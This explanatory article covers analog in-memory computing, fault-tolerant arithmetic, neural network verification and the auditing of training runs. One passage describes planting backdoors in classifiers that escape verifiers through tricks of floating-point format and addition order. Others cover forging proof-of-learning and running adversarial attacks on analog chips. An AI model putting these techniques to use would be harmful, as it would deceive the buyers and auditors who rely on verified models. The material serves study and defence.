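In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University combined bit-slicing with iterative refinement to solve matrix equations, which means finding the $x$ that satisfies $Ax = b$. Their solver contains a crossbar in a feedback loop with amplifiers. The circuit's voltages settle at an approximate solution in about 120 nanoseconds for a 4 × 4 matrix. In one test, its answers were off by an average of 18.6 percent, or about 2.4 bits of precision.

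Slicing cannot improve this circuit directly, because the inverse of a sum of matrices is not the sum of their inverses. The team therefore used the rough answer as a first guess. After each guess, the system calculates the residual $r = b - Ax$, where $x$ is the current guess. It then solves the equation again with $r$ in place of $b$ and adds the result to the guess.

Solving $0.8x = 0.4$ with a circuit whose answers are always 20 percent too large shows why this converges. The circuit first gives 0.6 instead of 0.5, which leaves a residual of −0.08. The correct adjustment would be −0.1, but the circuit gives −0.12, so the new guess is 0.48. The next guess is 0.504. The error falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and then to 0.004, even though the circuit's answers are still 20 percent too large.

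The residual has to be much more accurate than the guess, since any error in it would carry over directly into the final answer. Zuo and colleagues calculated it by bit-slicing on a second chip. That chip's devices have eight conductance levels, and all 400 cells tested reached the intended level. In a test with a 4 × 4 matrix of 12-bit numbers, all 1,152 partial results were exactly right.

For a 4 × 4 matrix of 24-bit numbers, the system gained about 3 bits of precision per cycle and reached 24 bits after nine cycles. It also inverted a 16 × 16 matrix by dividing it into smaller blocks, with relative errors of around $10^{-7}$ after ten cycles. In a wireless test with 128 receiving and 8 transmitting antennas, it made as many errors after three cycles as a digital processor using 32-bit floating-point numbers.

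The feedback circuit contains only the first slice, $A_0$, so refinement converges only if $A_0$ is close enough to the full matrix $A$. Formally, every eigenvalue of $I - AA_0^{-1}$ must have a magnitude below 1. Larger programming errors slow convergence. The circuit's rough answers are also worse for matrices with a high condition number, which measures how strongly a matrix amplifies errors. The first test matrix had a condition number of 7.7. For a matrix with a condition number of 1.6, the circuit's answers had 4 to 5 bits of precision.

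The residual can also be used to audit an answer. Anyone who has $A$, $b$ and the proposed $x$ can multiply $A$ by $x$ on an ordinary computer and compare the result with $b$. Whatever hardware produced $x$, its relative error is at most the condition number times the relative size of the residual. For example, if the condition number is 7.7 and the residual is a thousandth the size of $b$, the answer is off by at most 0.77 percent.

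Iterative refinement offers no shortcut for running a trained network, because a layer only multiplies its inputs by its weights, and calculating a residual would mean repeating that multiplication more accurately. It is mainly useful for solving equations, which includes some training methods. Checksums and slicing can help with inference.

Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* reported that the solver outperformed top-end GPUs by up to 1,000 times. That figure compares the solver with a single GPU core, because Zuo and colleagues divided the GPUs' speed by the number of cores, and an Nvidia H100 has thousands. It is also a projection that assumes faster amplifiers and larger arrays than the team has built. Using the response times they measured, they project about ten times the speed of one core for 128 × 128 matrices, and three to five times the energy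 efficiency of the digital processors. The efficiency figure does not depend on the number of cores, but it is still an estimate for a system that nobody has built.

### The AX100

Anatrix's AX100 puts the Peking University approach on a single chip. It uses about 80 milliwatts, according to *世界首颗：单次矩阵方程求解时间小于 100 纳秒，国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the chip solves a matrix equation in less than 100 nanoseconds, as the company claims, each solution uses less than 8 billionths of a joule. The company also tested a training method with the chip on two small models, each with fewer than 3 million parameters. According to Global Times, updating the parameters took 92 percent fewer resources for one model and 56 percent fewer for the other.

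Neither report gives the chip's precision or mentions an outside test. IT之家 credits the 2025 research with an error of about one in ten million, but this required repeated cycles. In those experiments, a single reading gave only about 2 to 5 bits of precision. Anatrix's chief executive, Xiang Rui, says the AX100 reads out its answer once, without iteration. The advertised speed and the published precision may therefore come from different operations, and a buyer would need to know how long the chip takes to reach a stated precision.

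Anatrix calls the AX100 the first fully integrated chip of its kind. *A fully integrated analogue closed-loop in-memory computing accelerator* (Mannocci, Pedretti and colleagues, 2026) also describes a fully integrated chip, with an analog feedback loop, two 64 × 64 arrays and its own converters, so the claim to be first must depend on how one defines the category. Mannocci and colleagues report that their chip's accuracy closely matches that of digital systems with equivalent precision, a more modest standard than 24 bits. Zhong Sun of Peking University is an author of both this paper and the 2025 one.

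### Digital gates with weak restoration

Digital engineers face a related problem when they lower the supply voltage to save energy. The energy needed to switch a gate grows with the square of the voltage, so going from 1 volt to 0.1 volts reduces that energy a hundredfold. But at such low voltages, random differences between transistors leave many gates unable to restore their inputs. Engineers long assumed that one such gate would ruin a whole circuit.

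McCourt, Fiete and colleagues dispute this in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026). A badly unbalanced gate gets stuck at 0 or 1 when run at 1 volt, but at around 0.1 volts it usually just makes the signal a little worse. If a 1 should be 100 millivolts and arrives at 90, a failed gate might pass on 85, and a healthy gate further along can bring it back up. The circuit gives a wrong bit only if several failed gates are close together.

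They simulated two kinds of adder and two kinds of multiplier with random transistor strengths. The results fit the rule

$$P_f \approx \tfrac{1}{2} N P_g^{\,k},$$

where $P_f$ is the probability that the circuit fails, $N$ is its number of gates, $P_g$ is the probability that one gate fails to restore its inputs, and $k$ is the number of gates that have to fail together. At the lowest voltage tested, about 80 millivolts, $k$ was around 8. If one gate in 100 fails, a circuit of 25,000 gates would then fail with a probability of about $10^{-12}$. Lowering the voltage also makes individual gates fail more often, so the gain is smaller than the growth of $k$ alone suggests.

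This rule is a fit to simulations. The paper derives an approximate formula for $P_g$ but does not prove the rule, and the authors have not built a chip. The rarest circuit failures they report have a probability of about $10^{-8}$, so a figure of $10^{-12}$ is an extrapolation. The rule covers only permanent differences between transistors, not the intermittent errors caused by thermal noise and late signals.

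For these other errors, the paper proposes error-correcting codes. A checksum row or column can correct one wrong entry in a matrix product. Inside the arithmetic circuits, a residue code can represent a 12-bit number with 19 bits, 58 percent more, and correct one error. Residue codes use remainders to check arithmetic. For example, 23 and 4 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 7. Multiplying those remainders gives 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, as does the correct product, 92. If the multiplier returns 93, the remainder is 2 and the circuit detects the error. It would miss an answer that is wrong by a multiple of 7. If all of this works, the team expects AI inference to use 10 to 100 times less energy.

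### Networks that tolerate dropped products

Detecting an error requires much less overhead than correcting it in hardware, so *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026), from the same group, proposes leaving the correction to the network. The paper describes a hypothetical chip that checks a running total after every four products. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues from the previous total.

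They simulated this by setting random blocks of four products to zero, each with probability $p$, during both training and use. They tried 17 values of $p$ between 0 and 0.2. At $p = 0.05$, a sum of 1,024 products loses about 13 of its 256 blocks. They added faults only to the matrix multiplications, which make up more than 99 percent of the arithmetic in large models. The simulation assumes that the chip detects every error, so it leaves out the occasional error that passes a residue check.

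The team trained thousands of language models with 8 million to 930 million parameters, using 40,000 GPU-hours. They measured overhead by finding the size of the model on perfect hardware that predicts text as well as each model on faulty hardware. If a 900-million-parameter model on faulty hardware only matches a 450-million-parameter model on perfect hardware, its useful capacity is one half. In the curves they fitted, useful capacity falls as models grow, then rises beyond a certain size. With simple repetition, it would keep falling towards zero. They take the rise as a sign that the models learn something like an efficient error-correcting code, though they have not yet identified such a code in the networks.

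The researchers conjecture that there is a threshold, a fault rate below which useful capacity never falls to zero, however large the model. They have not proved this or measured the threshold. Their data are consistent with capacity either levelling off or collapsing in much larger models. Testing models with about 100 billion parameters would take around 100 million GPU-hours, 2,500 times as many as the study used. An earlier proof by Zlokapa and others, which the paper cites, shows that some neural networks can compute any function reliably with faulty parts, but not necessarily efficiently.

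As $p$ increases, a robust model also needs more training text to reach the same quality. But models trained without faults did far worse on faulty hardware, and at high fault rates, more training could reduce their performance. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity as long as the fault rate in use was no higher than in training.

These results do not apply directly to analog crossbars, where nearly every product is slightly wrong and no check replaces bad ones with zeros. They also concern average prediction error, not repeatability, and the dropped products differ from run to run.

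### The cost of exactness

Correction uses up part of the energy and area that analog hardware saves. Storing a 24-bit number takes eight three-bit devices. In the 12-bit test by Zuo and colleagues, computing each residual took 96 passes through the arrays, one for each combination of four slices, 12 input bits and two signs. A neural network usually needs less precision. With 8-bit weights and nonnegative 8-bit inputs, the same method would need three devices per weight and 24 passes, where an uncorrected crossbar needs one.

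Every pass also requires analog-to-digital conversion, and Zuo and colleagues found that the converters dominate the area of their design. Ulmann and colleagues are optimistic about this overhead for equation solvers, because slices produce a range of sums narrow enough for 4- to 8-bit converters. Sun co-wrote that part of their review, so it is not an independent assessment of his method.

Bit-slicing also makes the hardware more digital. In the Peking University multiplier, each device holds one of eight separated levels, and the converter rounds each column sum to a whole number before the next step. The circuit still adds by combining currents, but the rounding makes the result digital. The feedback circuit in the same system is analog because nothing restores its voltages while they settle. The weights in Song and colleagues' design are also analog, however precise they are, because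 no circuit returns a drifting device to its intended value.

This distinction matters more for repeatability than the number of bits does. As long as its errors stay below half a step, the sliced multiplier gives the same result every time, on any chip that holds the same digits. An analog multiplier with an error of $10^{-15}$ would be accurate enough for almost any purpose, but two runs could still differ in the last digit. In low-voltage digital logic, signals can be as imprecise as those of an analog circuit for several gates in a row, and the final bits will still be exactly right if enough properly working gates follow.

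## Proofs and attack tests on trained networks

A chip that computes every sum exactly can still give wrong answers, because a small change in the input may change the network's decision. Engineers check for such weaknesses in two ways. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. An attack test searches the set for an input that violates the property. Finding one disproves the property, but a failed search does not prove it, because a better search might still find a violation.

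### Following intervals through a network

The two-weight network from the first section (weights 0.5 and −0.3) gives 0.26 for the inputs 1.0 and 0.8. This is just below its threshold of 0.27, so it outputs no. Suppose each input may be off by up to 0.01. The sum is largest when the first input is 1.01 and the second is 0.79, which gives 0.268. This one calculation proves that the output is no for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the inputs may be off by up to 0.02, then 1.02 and 0.78 are a counterexample, because they give 0.276, which is above the threshold.

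Programs called verifiers do this for whole networks. They usually try to prove local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given picture, such as a change of one brightness level in every pixel, alters the network's answer. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper limit for every sum in a layer, applies the layer's fixed function to both limits, and uses the results as the input ranges for the next layer.

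Interval limits are safe but often much too wide, because the method does not track which values depend on the same input. Suppose one unit outputs $x$, another outputs $x - 0.1$, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 0.1. But if $x$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the two intervals are 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6, and subtracting them gives −0.1 to 0.3. Better verifiers pass formulas in $x$ from layer to layer instead of numbers, so the $x$ cancels.

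The function that replaces negative sums with zero complicates this, because it has a bend at zero. If a sum $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, the verifier can use a straight line as an upper limit:

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

If $z$ is between −1 and 1, the line is at 0.5 when $z$ is 0, although the true value is 0. If such gaps prevent a proof, the verifier can split the problem into one case where $z$ is negative and one where it is positive. The function is straight in each case, so the gap disappears. Splitting twenty units with a bend in this way could produce about a million cases, though a proof often succeeds after far fewer splits.

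A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Adding case splits can make it complete, given enough time.

### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while most of the other image classifiers had between about half a million and 8 million. The largest network's tasks ranged from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. A network's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved all of its tasks.

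Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. One set of tasks used two image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each, which their designers deliberately made shallow and narrow. Qwen3-235B, the language model in the repeatability tests described earlier, is about 3 million times as large.

How much of the input space a proof can cover also depends on the number of inputs. One set of tasks uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and only five inputs, so a property can cover a large part of all possible flight situations. For image classifiers, a proof usually covers only inputs very close to one image.

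The competition's leading tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks in the main part of the competition, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. In a separate test, a competition organiser ran it on six classifiers that he had trained to be provably robust. One of them classified 83.5 percent of test pictures correctly. For 66.0 percent, the tool proved that changing every value by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels would leave the correct answer unchanged. A similar network classified 57.2 percent correctly, and the tool proved that 35.5 percent would stay correct under changes of up to 8 levels. Across all six networks, the tool left about 5 percent of the 60,000 tasks unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

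Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and an unfinished tool did so 955 times. The organisers included tasks with known answers to expose such errors. They want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### When the proof and the program differ

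Most verifiers analyse the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the chip that runs it rounds numbers. For example, SoftSign, a common function between layers, never decreases in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes decreases, so a proof that relies on this property would not hold for the program. Tools that analyse program code directly could in principle include every rounding step, but earlier attempts to use them on neural networks had mixed results.

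Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They adjusted the brightness of a picture until the network only just passed as robust around it under MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They then found a nearby picture on which the network's preferred category was barely ahead. Finally, they added random changes, each at most 0.0000002, until rounding in the real program changed the answer. This produced pictures that the verifier had ruled out, and it worked for several common ways of programming the same layer.

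These pictures lie at the edge of what the verifier accepted, so an honest developer could exclude them by requiring a lead larger than any possible rounding error. Jia and Rinard say that the required lead must come from a correct or cautious model of the arithmetic, and that adjusting settings by trial and error is not enough. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the network's weights can mislead a verifier more easily.

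In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's answers. The network caused numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation software, so the verifier missed the backdoor. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes this attack and adds another. The new attack misleads verifiers that correctly analyse the exact real-number network, because the deployed program behaves differently from that network.

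The trick relies on a large number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so

$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216$$

gives 0 when added from left to right. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. Szász and colleagues built a unit that computes this sum and connected it to a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 percent of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. The input does not trigger the backdoor, so testing the network on more pictures with the wrong number format would never reveal it.

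Other versions detect the order of addition. If a chip adds 512 copies of 1/256 and then a sufficiently large number, the copies first sum to 2, which is not lost to rounding when the large number is added. If it adds the large number first, each copy is lost to rounding. Subtracting the large number then leaves 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. A verifier that follows only the first order calculates exactly 2 and misses the possible result of 0.

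The order can depend on the batch size, as in the language-model tests. One of the networks classified 98.11 percent of the pictures correctly when a GPU processed them in batches of ten, but 0.11 percent when the same software processed them one at a time. Szász and colleagues tested three order-sensitive networks in eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size. They also ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on all the networks.

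| What triggers the backdoor | Where it became active | Verifier configurations that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | In one of two formats | 0 of 10 |
| Many possible orders of addition | In 5 of 8 combinations | 10 of 10 |
| Fewer orders, hard for verifiers | In 1 of 8 combinations | 4 of 10 |
| Very few orders | In none of the 8 | 0 of 10 |

The four successes with the harder network appear to have been luck, because Szász and colleagues prove that the methods used cannot guarantee that they cover every order. They suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is computationally hard.

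These backdoors require a malicious supplier, and nothing here suggests that ordinary networks contain them by accident. They matter to a buyer who accepts a network because a verifier approved it. The remedy is to fix the order of additions and the number format, and have the verifier use the same ones. To make results repeatable, developers introduced kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, and these kernels would also help with proofs. But each proof would apply only to that configuration, and a new type of GPU might require another proof.

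The competition organisers met the same difficulty in judging counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the network's output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, they did not penalise the tool that proposed the counterexample, but they also did not count the result against a tool that had proved the property holds. They acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases always depends on the program that runs the network.

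### Exact proofs for quantized networks

As explained earlier, integer arithmetic avoids the problem of order. The verifier has to analyse the quantized network itself, because rounding the weights creates a new network, and a proof about the original may not apply to it. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights each, nearly all restricted to −1 or 1.

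A quantized network has finitely many inputs, so a computer can in principle always determine whether a property holds, unlike in the uncomputable problems discussed earlier. The difficulty is how long this can take. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture can stay the same or move up or down by one level, there are more than $10^{1465}$ possible pictures.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for networks with a fixed number format. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is also NP-complete for networks that calculate exactly with fractions, so by this measure quantization does not change how hard verification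 is.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and therefore probably harder than an NP-complete problem, if the property can refer to individual bits of the output. Alsmann and colleagues later argued that the extra difficulty comes from this richer language for stating properties, not from quantization.

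Their own theorems suggest that the language is only part of the explanation. With a fixed number format, the problem remains NP-complete even if the property refers to individual bits. The PSPACE result applies when the number format is specified separately as part of the input. A bit width of 1,000,000, for example, takes only seven digits to write but requires calculations with a million bits. Real chips use formats such as 8 or 32 bits, so the PSPACE result is a poor guide to how hard their networks are to verify.

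### Proofs when the weights are uncertain

On an analog chip, the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs. If each weight of the two-weight network can be off by at most 0.01, the sum for the inputs 1.0 and 0.8 can change by at most

$$0.01 \times 1.0 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.018.$$

The sum therefore lies between 0.242 and 0.278 on every such chip, which proves that it stays below 0.28. It can exceed 0.27, since a chip with weights of 0.51 and −0.29 gives 0.278. If the inputs may also be off by 0.01, the largest possible sum is 0.286, so the 0.28 bound no longer holds.

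A verifier can extend this to a whole network by giving every weight an interval, but the limits quickly become too wide to be useful, because the largest possible shift in a big layer is far greater than the typical shift. A more precise verifier could narrow some of these limits, but imprecise calculation accounts for only part of their width. Qin and colleagues describe a search that found harmful weight errors, all within the permitted range, so no correct verifier could prove that all chips work for those networks.

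The proof also needs a strict maximum for each error, which physical devices may not have, as the few large programming errors on the IBM speech chips suggest. Suppose instead that the errors in the two-weight network are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sum then has a standard deviation of

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 0.0128.$$

It exceeds 0.27, and so reverses the answer, on about 22 percent of chips. It exceeds 0.28 on about 6 percent, which the earlier calculation had ruled out. The proof is correct, but the errors on these chips don't satisfy its assumption.

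The calculation also assumes that the errors in the two weights are independent. If both weights are always off by the same amount in the same direction, the standard deviation rises to 0.018 and the answer changes on about 29 percent of chips. A proof for a digital chip also relies on physical assumptions, since a defective processor can return a wrong sum, but digital chips without defects follow their rounding rules exactly. For an analog chip, engineers have to measure the size of the errors, and the proof depends on the accuracy of that measurement.

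Measuring a particular chip can tighten its proof. If engineers measure weights of 0.502 and −0.299, each to within 0.001, the sum lies between 0.261 and 0.2646, so this chip's stored weights give the right answer. The proof then covers only that chip, and it holds only until drift moves either weight out of its measured range.

### What 300 trials without a failure show

For a network with many layers, nobody can usually calculate the share of bad chips with a short formula, but a manufacturer can estimate it by testing a random sample. If 1 percent of all chips failed a certain test, the probability that 300 randomly chosen chips would all pass is

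$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

Such a run of luck is unlikely, so 300 passes show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$. The 34 years of failure-free testing for the lowest safety level in IEC 61508 come from the same rule. If two of the 300 chips fail, the limit rises to about 2.1 percent. The 95 percent confidence means that if many manufacturers used this method, at most about one in 20 would get a limit below the true failure rate.

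The scope of the limit depends on what the trials varied. Testing 300 pictures on one chip gives a limit for that chip on pictures of that type. Testing one picture on 300 chips gives a limit for the whole production, but only for that picture. Testing one picture 300 times on one chip gives a result only about read noise. The trials must also be independent, and chips from the same wafer may not be, because they can share a defect.

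A guarantee based on sampling stops applying when the chip changes. In the floating-gate simulations described earlier, the larger classifier misclassified 19.7 percent of pictures 10 days after writing and 21.7 percent after 60 days, even with both corrections. A certificate issued on day 10 stating an error rate of at most 21 percent could have been correct then and false by day 60. The operator could repeat the test on a schedule, or spread the trials randomly over the period between two rewrites of the weights. The second option would give an upper limit on the average error rate over that period, but not on the error rate on its last day.

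### A chip that passes on uncertain cases

RACE-AIMC, in which Yousuf and Lueker-Boden correct a chip's lasting bias, uses this kind of guarantee to decide when to rely on an analog chip. The chip answers only if its highest logit is well ahead of the second highest. Otherwise, a digital processor takes over. The guarantee covers the chip's own answers, with a target of at most 10 percent wrong.

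The method uses three separate sets of pictures. The first 3,000 are for measuring the bias. The software uses another 2,000 to choose how large the lead must be. It sorts these pictures by lead and accepts as many as it can while keeping the upper limit on the error rate at 8 percent, which leaves some room below the target. It also picks the chip that answers the most pictures per unit of energy. The engineers then fix these choices and test them once on the last 5,000 pictures.

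The engineers must keep the last set separate because if they tried many thresholds on the same pictures and kept the best, they would partly select for luck, and the calculated limit would be too low. In the first of five simulated runs, the chip answered about 3,545 of the 5,000 pictures and got about 203 of those wrong, or 5.7 percent. The standard calculation gives an upper limit of 6.4 percent on the error rate at 95 percent confidence.

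All five runs met the target. Their limits averaged 7.8 percent, and the highest was 8.9 percent. The chip answered about 71 percent of the pictures itself. With the digital processor handling the rest, overall accuracy was 81.4 percent, the same as for the digital network alone. When the researchers removed the safety margin and set the threshold for 10 percent, the chip answered more pictures, but only three of the five runs passed the final test.

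The guarantee limits only the average error rate over all accepted pictures, so the chip could be wrong much more often about one category than about the others. It also does not show how certain any single answer is. Each of the five results holds separately with 95 percent confidence, but the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75 percent. Most importantly, the guarantee applies only if the pictures in use come from the same source as those in the test. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden state that engineers have to repeat the certification after drift or a change in the data, the temperature or the selection rule.

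Results also depend on chip quality. Excluding the mildest of the six simulated chips lowered the share of pictures the method could answer in analog form from 71 to 59 percent. With only the three harshest chips, the share was 6 percent, and one of five runs failed the final test. This is a sensible way to fail, because a bad chip mostly causes work to move to the digital processor instead of producing bad answers.

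The reported energy saving of 69 percent is relative to running all six analog chips on every picture. In the same energy model, the digital processor uses 4 microjoules per picture and the combined system uses 2, which would save about half the energy of an all-digital classifier. Both savings are model estimates rather than measurements, and they exclude the network's early layers, which run digitally in every case.

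### Adversarial inputs on an analog chip

A low average error rate offers little protection against someone who chooses inputs to cause errors. An adversarial input is one an attacker has altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Analog noise might make such inputs harder to find, because the attacker cannot predict exactly what the chip will compute. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested this idea on a real IBM chip with phase-change memory.

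The network sorted small pictures into ten categories. After training with added noise, it correctly classified 84.3 percent of test pictures on the chip, about 4 percentage points fewer than the original network in software. The researchers used three attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Square changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. OnePixel alters very few pixels. The researchers measured the attacks' success rate only on pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

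All three attacks succeeded least often on the analog chip. Training with noise already made the software version of the network harder to attack than the original, and a digital accelerator with 4-bit weights was harder still. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers prepared the attacks on the digital versions using the target systems themselves, but prepared those on the analog chip using a software model of it, which gives the attacker less information.

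They therefore ran a second experiment with 1,000 pictures, in which the attacker had full access to the chip. To work out the weights, the attacker sent 2,000 test inputs through each crossbar and calculated which weights best explained the outputs. The attack program then used these weights and the chip's intermediate results to choose each change to the picture. These attacks worked better than those prepared on the software model, but not as well as equivalent attacks on the digital accelerator.

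Noise may hide a network's weaknesses without removing them. If raising the first input of the two-weight network by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.005, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, an attacker who compares one reading before the change with one after it will get the direction wrong about 36 percent of the time. Comparing averages of 100 readings each reduces this to about once in 5,000 attempts. An attacker who can take many readings can therefore find the harmful direction almost as reliably as on a chip with little noise.

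The experiments answer this only in part. Square and OnePixel do not use the direction in which the error grows, so a defence that merely hides that direction should fail against them. Both attacks did worse on the analog chip, but they still compare scores to decide which changes to keep, and noise can mislead those comparisons too. Estimating the weights from 2,000 inputs averages out some of the noise. As Lammie and colleagues describe the attack, though, each step uses the chip's latest outputs, not an average over repeated runs of the same picture. An attack that used such an average would be a stronger test. Until someone runs it, the measured protection is best read as protection against these particular attacks.

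A better reply is that averaging cannot remove errors that stay fixed after writing. In simulations with PGD, Lammie and colleagues found that fixed errors and noise that changes during use gave about the same protection when both lowered accuracy by the same amount. This suggests that much of the protection does not depend on confusing the attacker with changing outputs. An attacker who has the chip can measure its fixed errors, but pictures altered to fool that chip may fail on others. This would be an obstacle for someone trying to fool thousands of cameras with one altered road sign.

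Drift also makes the attack harder, because the chip's weights change during a long attack. Each step has to wait for the result of the last, and averaging makes the attack longer still. The attacker can re-estimate the weights, but only with continued access to the hardware.

The researchers also simulated a language network with 125 million parameters that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and again found some additional protection. They acknowledge that dedicated defences may be more effective. They expect the protection to shrink as engineers make analog chips more accurate, and suggest that designers could deliberately keep or add certain types of noise. If that noise changes from run to run, it would also make logged decisions harder to reproduce.

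## Copying, inspecting and auditing a trained model

A proof or an attack test applies to one particular list of weights, so anyone who relies on the result has to know that the network in use has the same weights. On digital hardware the list is a file, and a program can compute its hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing a single weight changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash shows that the network in use has the weights that were tested. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the complete training state of a model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds.

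An exact file also allows perfect copies, so several teams can test the same model at once, and damage to one copy doesn't affect the others. Evaluators can record any activation (any number the network computes on the way to its output) because software can save it without changing the calculation. They can also run controlled experiments. For example, an evaluator can save a model's state halfway through an answer, set one activation to zero, and continue with the same seed and the same order of additions. Any change in the rest of the answer must then come from zeroing that activation. The evaluator can test many other changes from the same saved state.

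A hash identifies a file, but it does not show which file a server is running. A company might serve a more heavily rounded model to save money, skip part of a training run that a client has paid for, or make a mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to the reference version in their use of software tools. To catch such problems, an auditor has to repeat some of the computation and compare the results.

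### Replaying a training run

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an early audit for training. The trainer regularly saves the weights. A verifier picks some of the intervals between saves, typically those in which the weights changed most, repeats the training for each one, and checks that the result is close to the weights saved at its end. The verifier cannot require an exact match because different GPU types round differently.

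This tolerance makes forgery possible. Suppose the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.1. If a forger claims steps so small that neither the real step nor the invented one moves the weights by more than 0.05, every invented step passes. Later researchers demonstrated several practical attacks. The method also needs a lot of storage. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) puts it at 2.78 gigabytes per training step for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters.

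Srivastava and colleagues make the replay exact, so that the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after every layer, which removes most of the differences between GPUs. For a few values, two GPUs' results still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 1.2349 and 1.2351 become 1.23 and 1.24 when rounded to two decimal places. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The log has to leave out values that are already close to a rounded number, because if the trainer logged "down" for 1.2301, an auditor who got 1.2299 would round it to 1.22 instead of 1.23.

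The two sides then arrange the hashes of their saved states in a Merkle tree. They hash each pair of hashes together, then pair and hash the results, until a single root hash remains. If the roots match, all the saved states match. If they differ, the auditor follows the mismatch down the tree to the first state that differs, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 states. A judge only has to examine the training between that state and the one before it.

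The method reproduced training exactly for every pairing of three GPU types, both for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with the method. For GPT-2, the log was about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 43 gigabytes for one pass through the training text, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions per step.

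A dishonest trainer could misuse those decisions to choose the model it likes best. Twenty borderline values can round in about a million combinations, each of which leads to a slightly different model. But all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues also found that rounding differences change a model much less than shuffling the training examples does. They do not settle which properties a trainer could select for this way.

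### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

In the scheme just described, the client has to trust an auditor, who needs enough computing power to repeat the whole training run. Arun and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Gensyn, remove both requirements. The client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. The client can act as the referee.

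The providers first send hashes of their saved states, and the referee finds the interval in which the hashes first differ. The providers rerun that interval, saving more often, and repeat the process until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. If they save 20 states in each round, the reruns add only about 5 percent to the original work. The providers then send hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where they had the same inputs but different outputs, and recalculates only that one.

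The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. If all of them return the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the error goes undetected. Providers that rent machines in the same data centre might share a fault.

Honest providers' results have to match to the last bit, even on different GPUs. Gensyn's software achieves this by doing additions in the same order on every type of GPU. On an A100, this made running a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take 58 percent longer and training it take 67 percent longer. With an 8-billion-parameter model, running took 98 percent longer and fine-tuning took 126 percent longer. The software handled only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, so it did not cover the large training runs that would most need an audit. The client also pays for the job at least twice. This still takes far less work than a cryptographic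 proof that the computation was correct, which requires at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

### Accepting small differences

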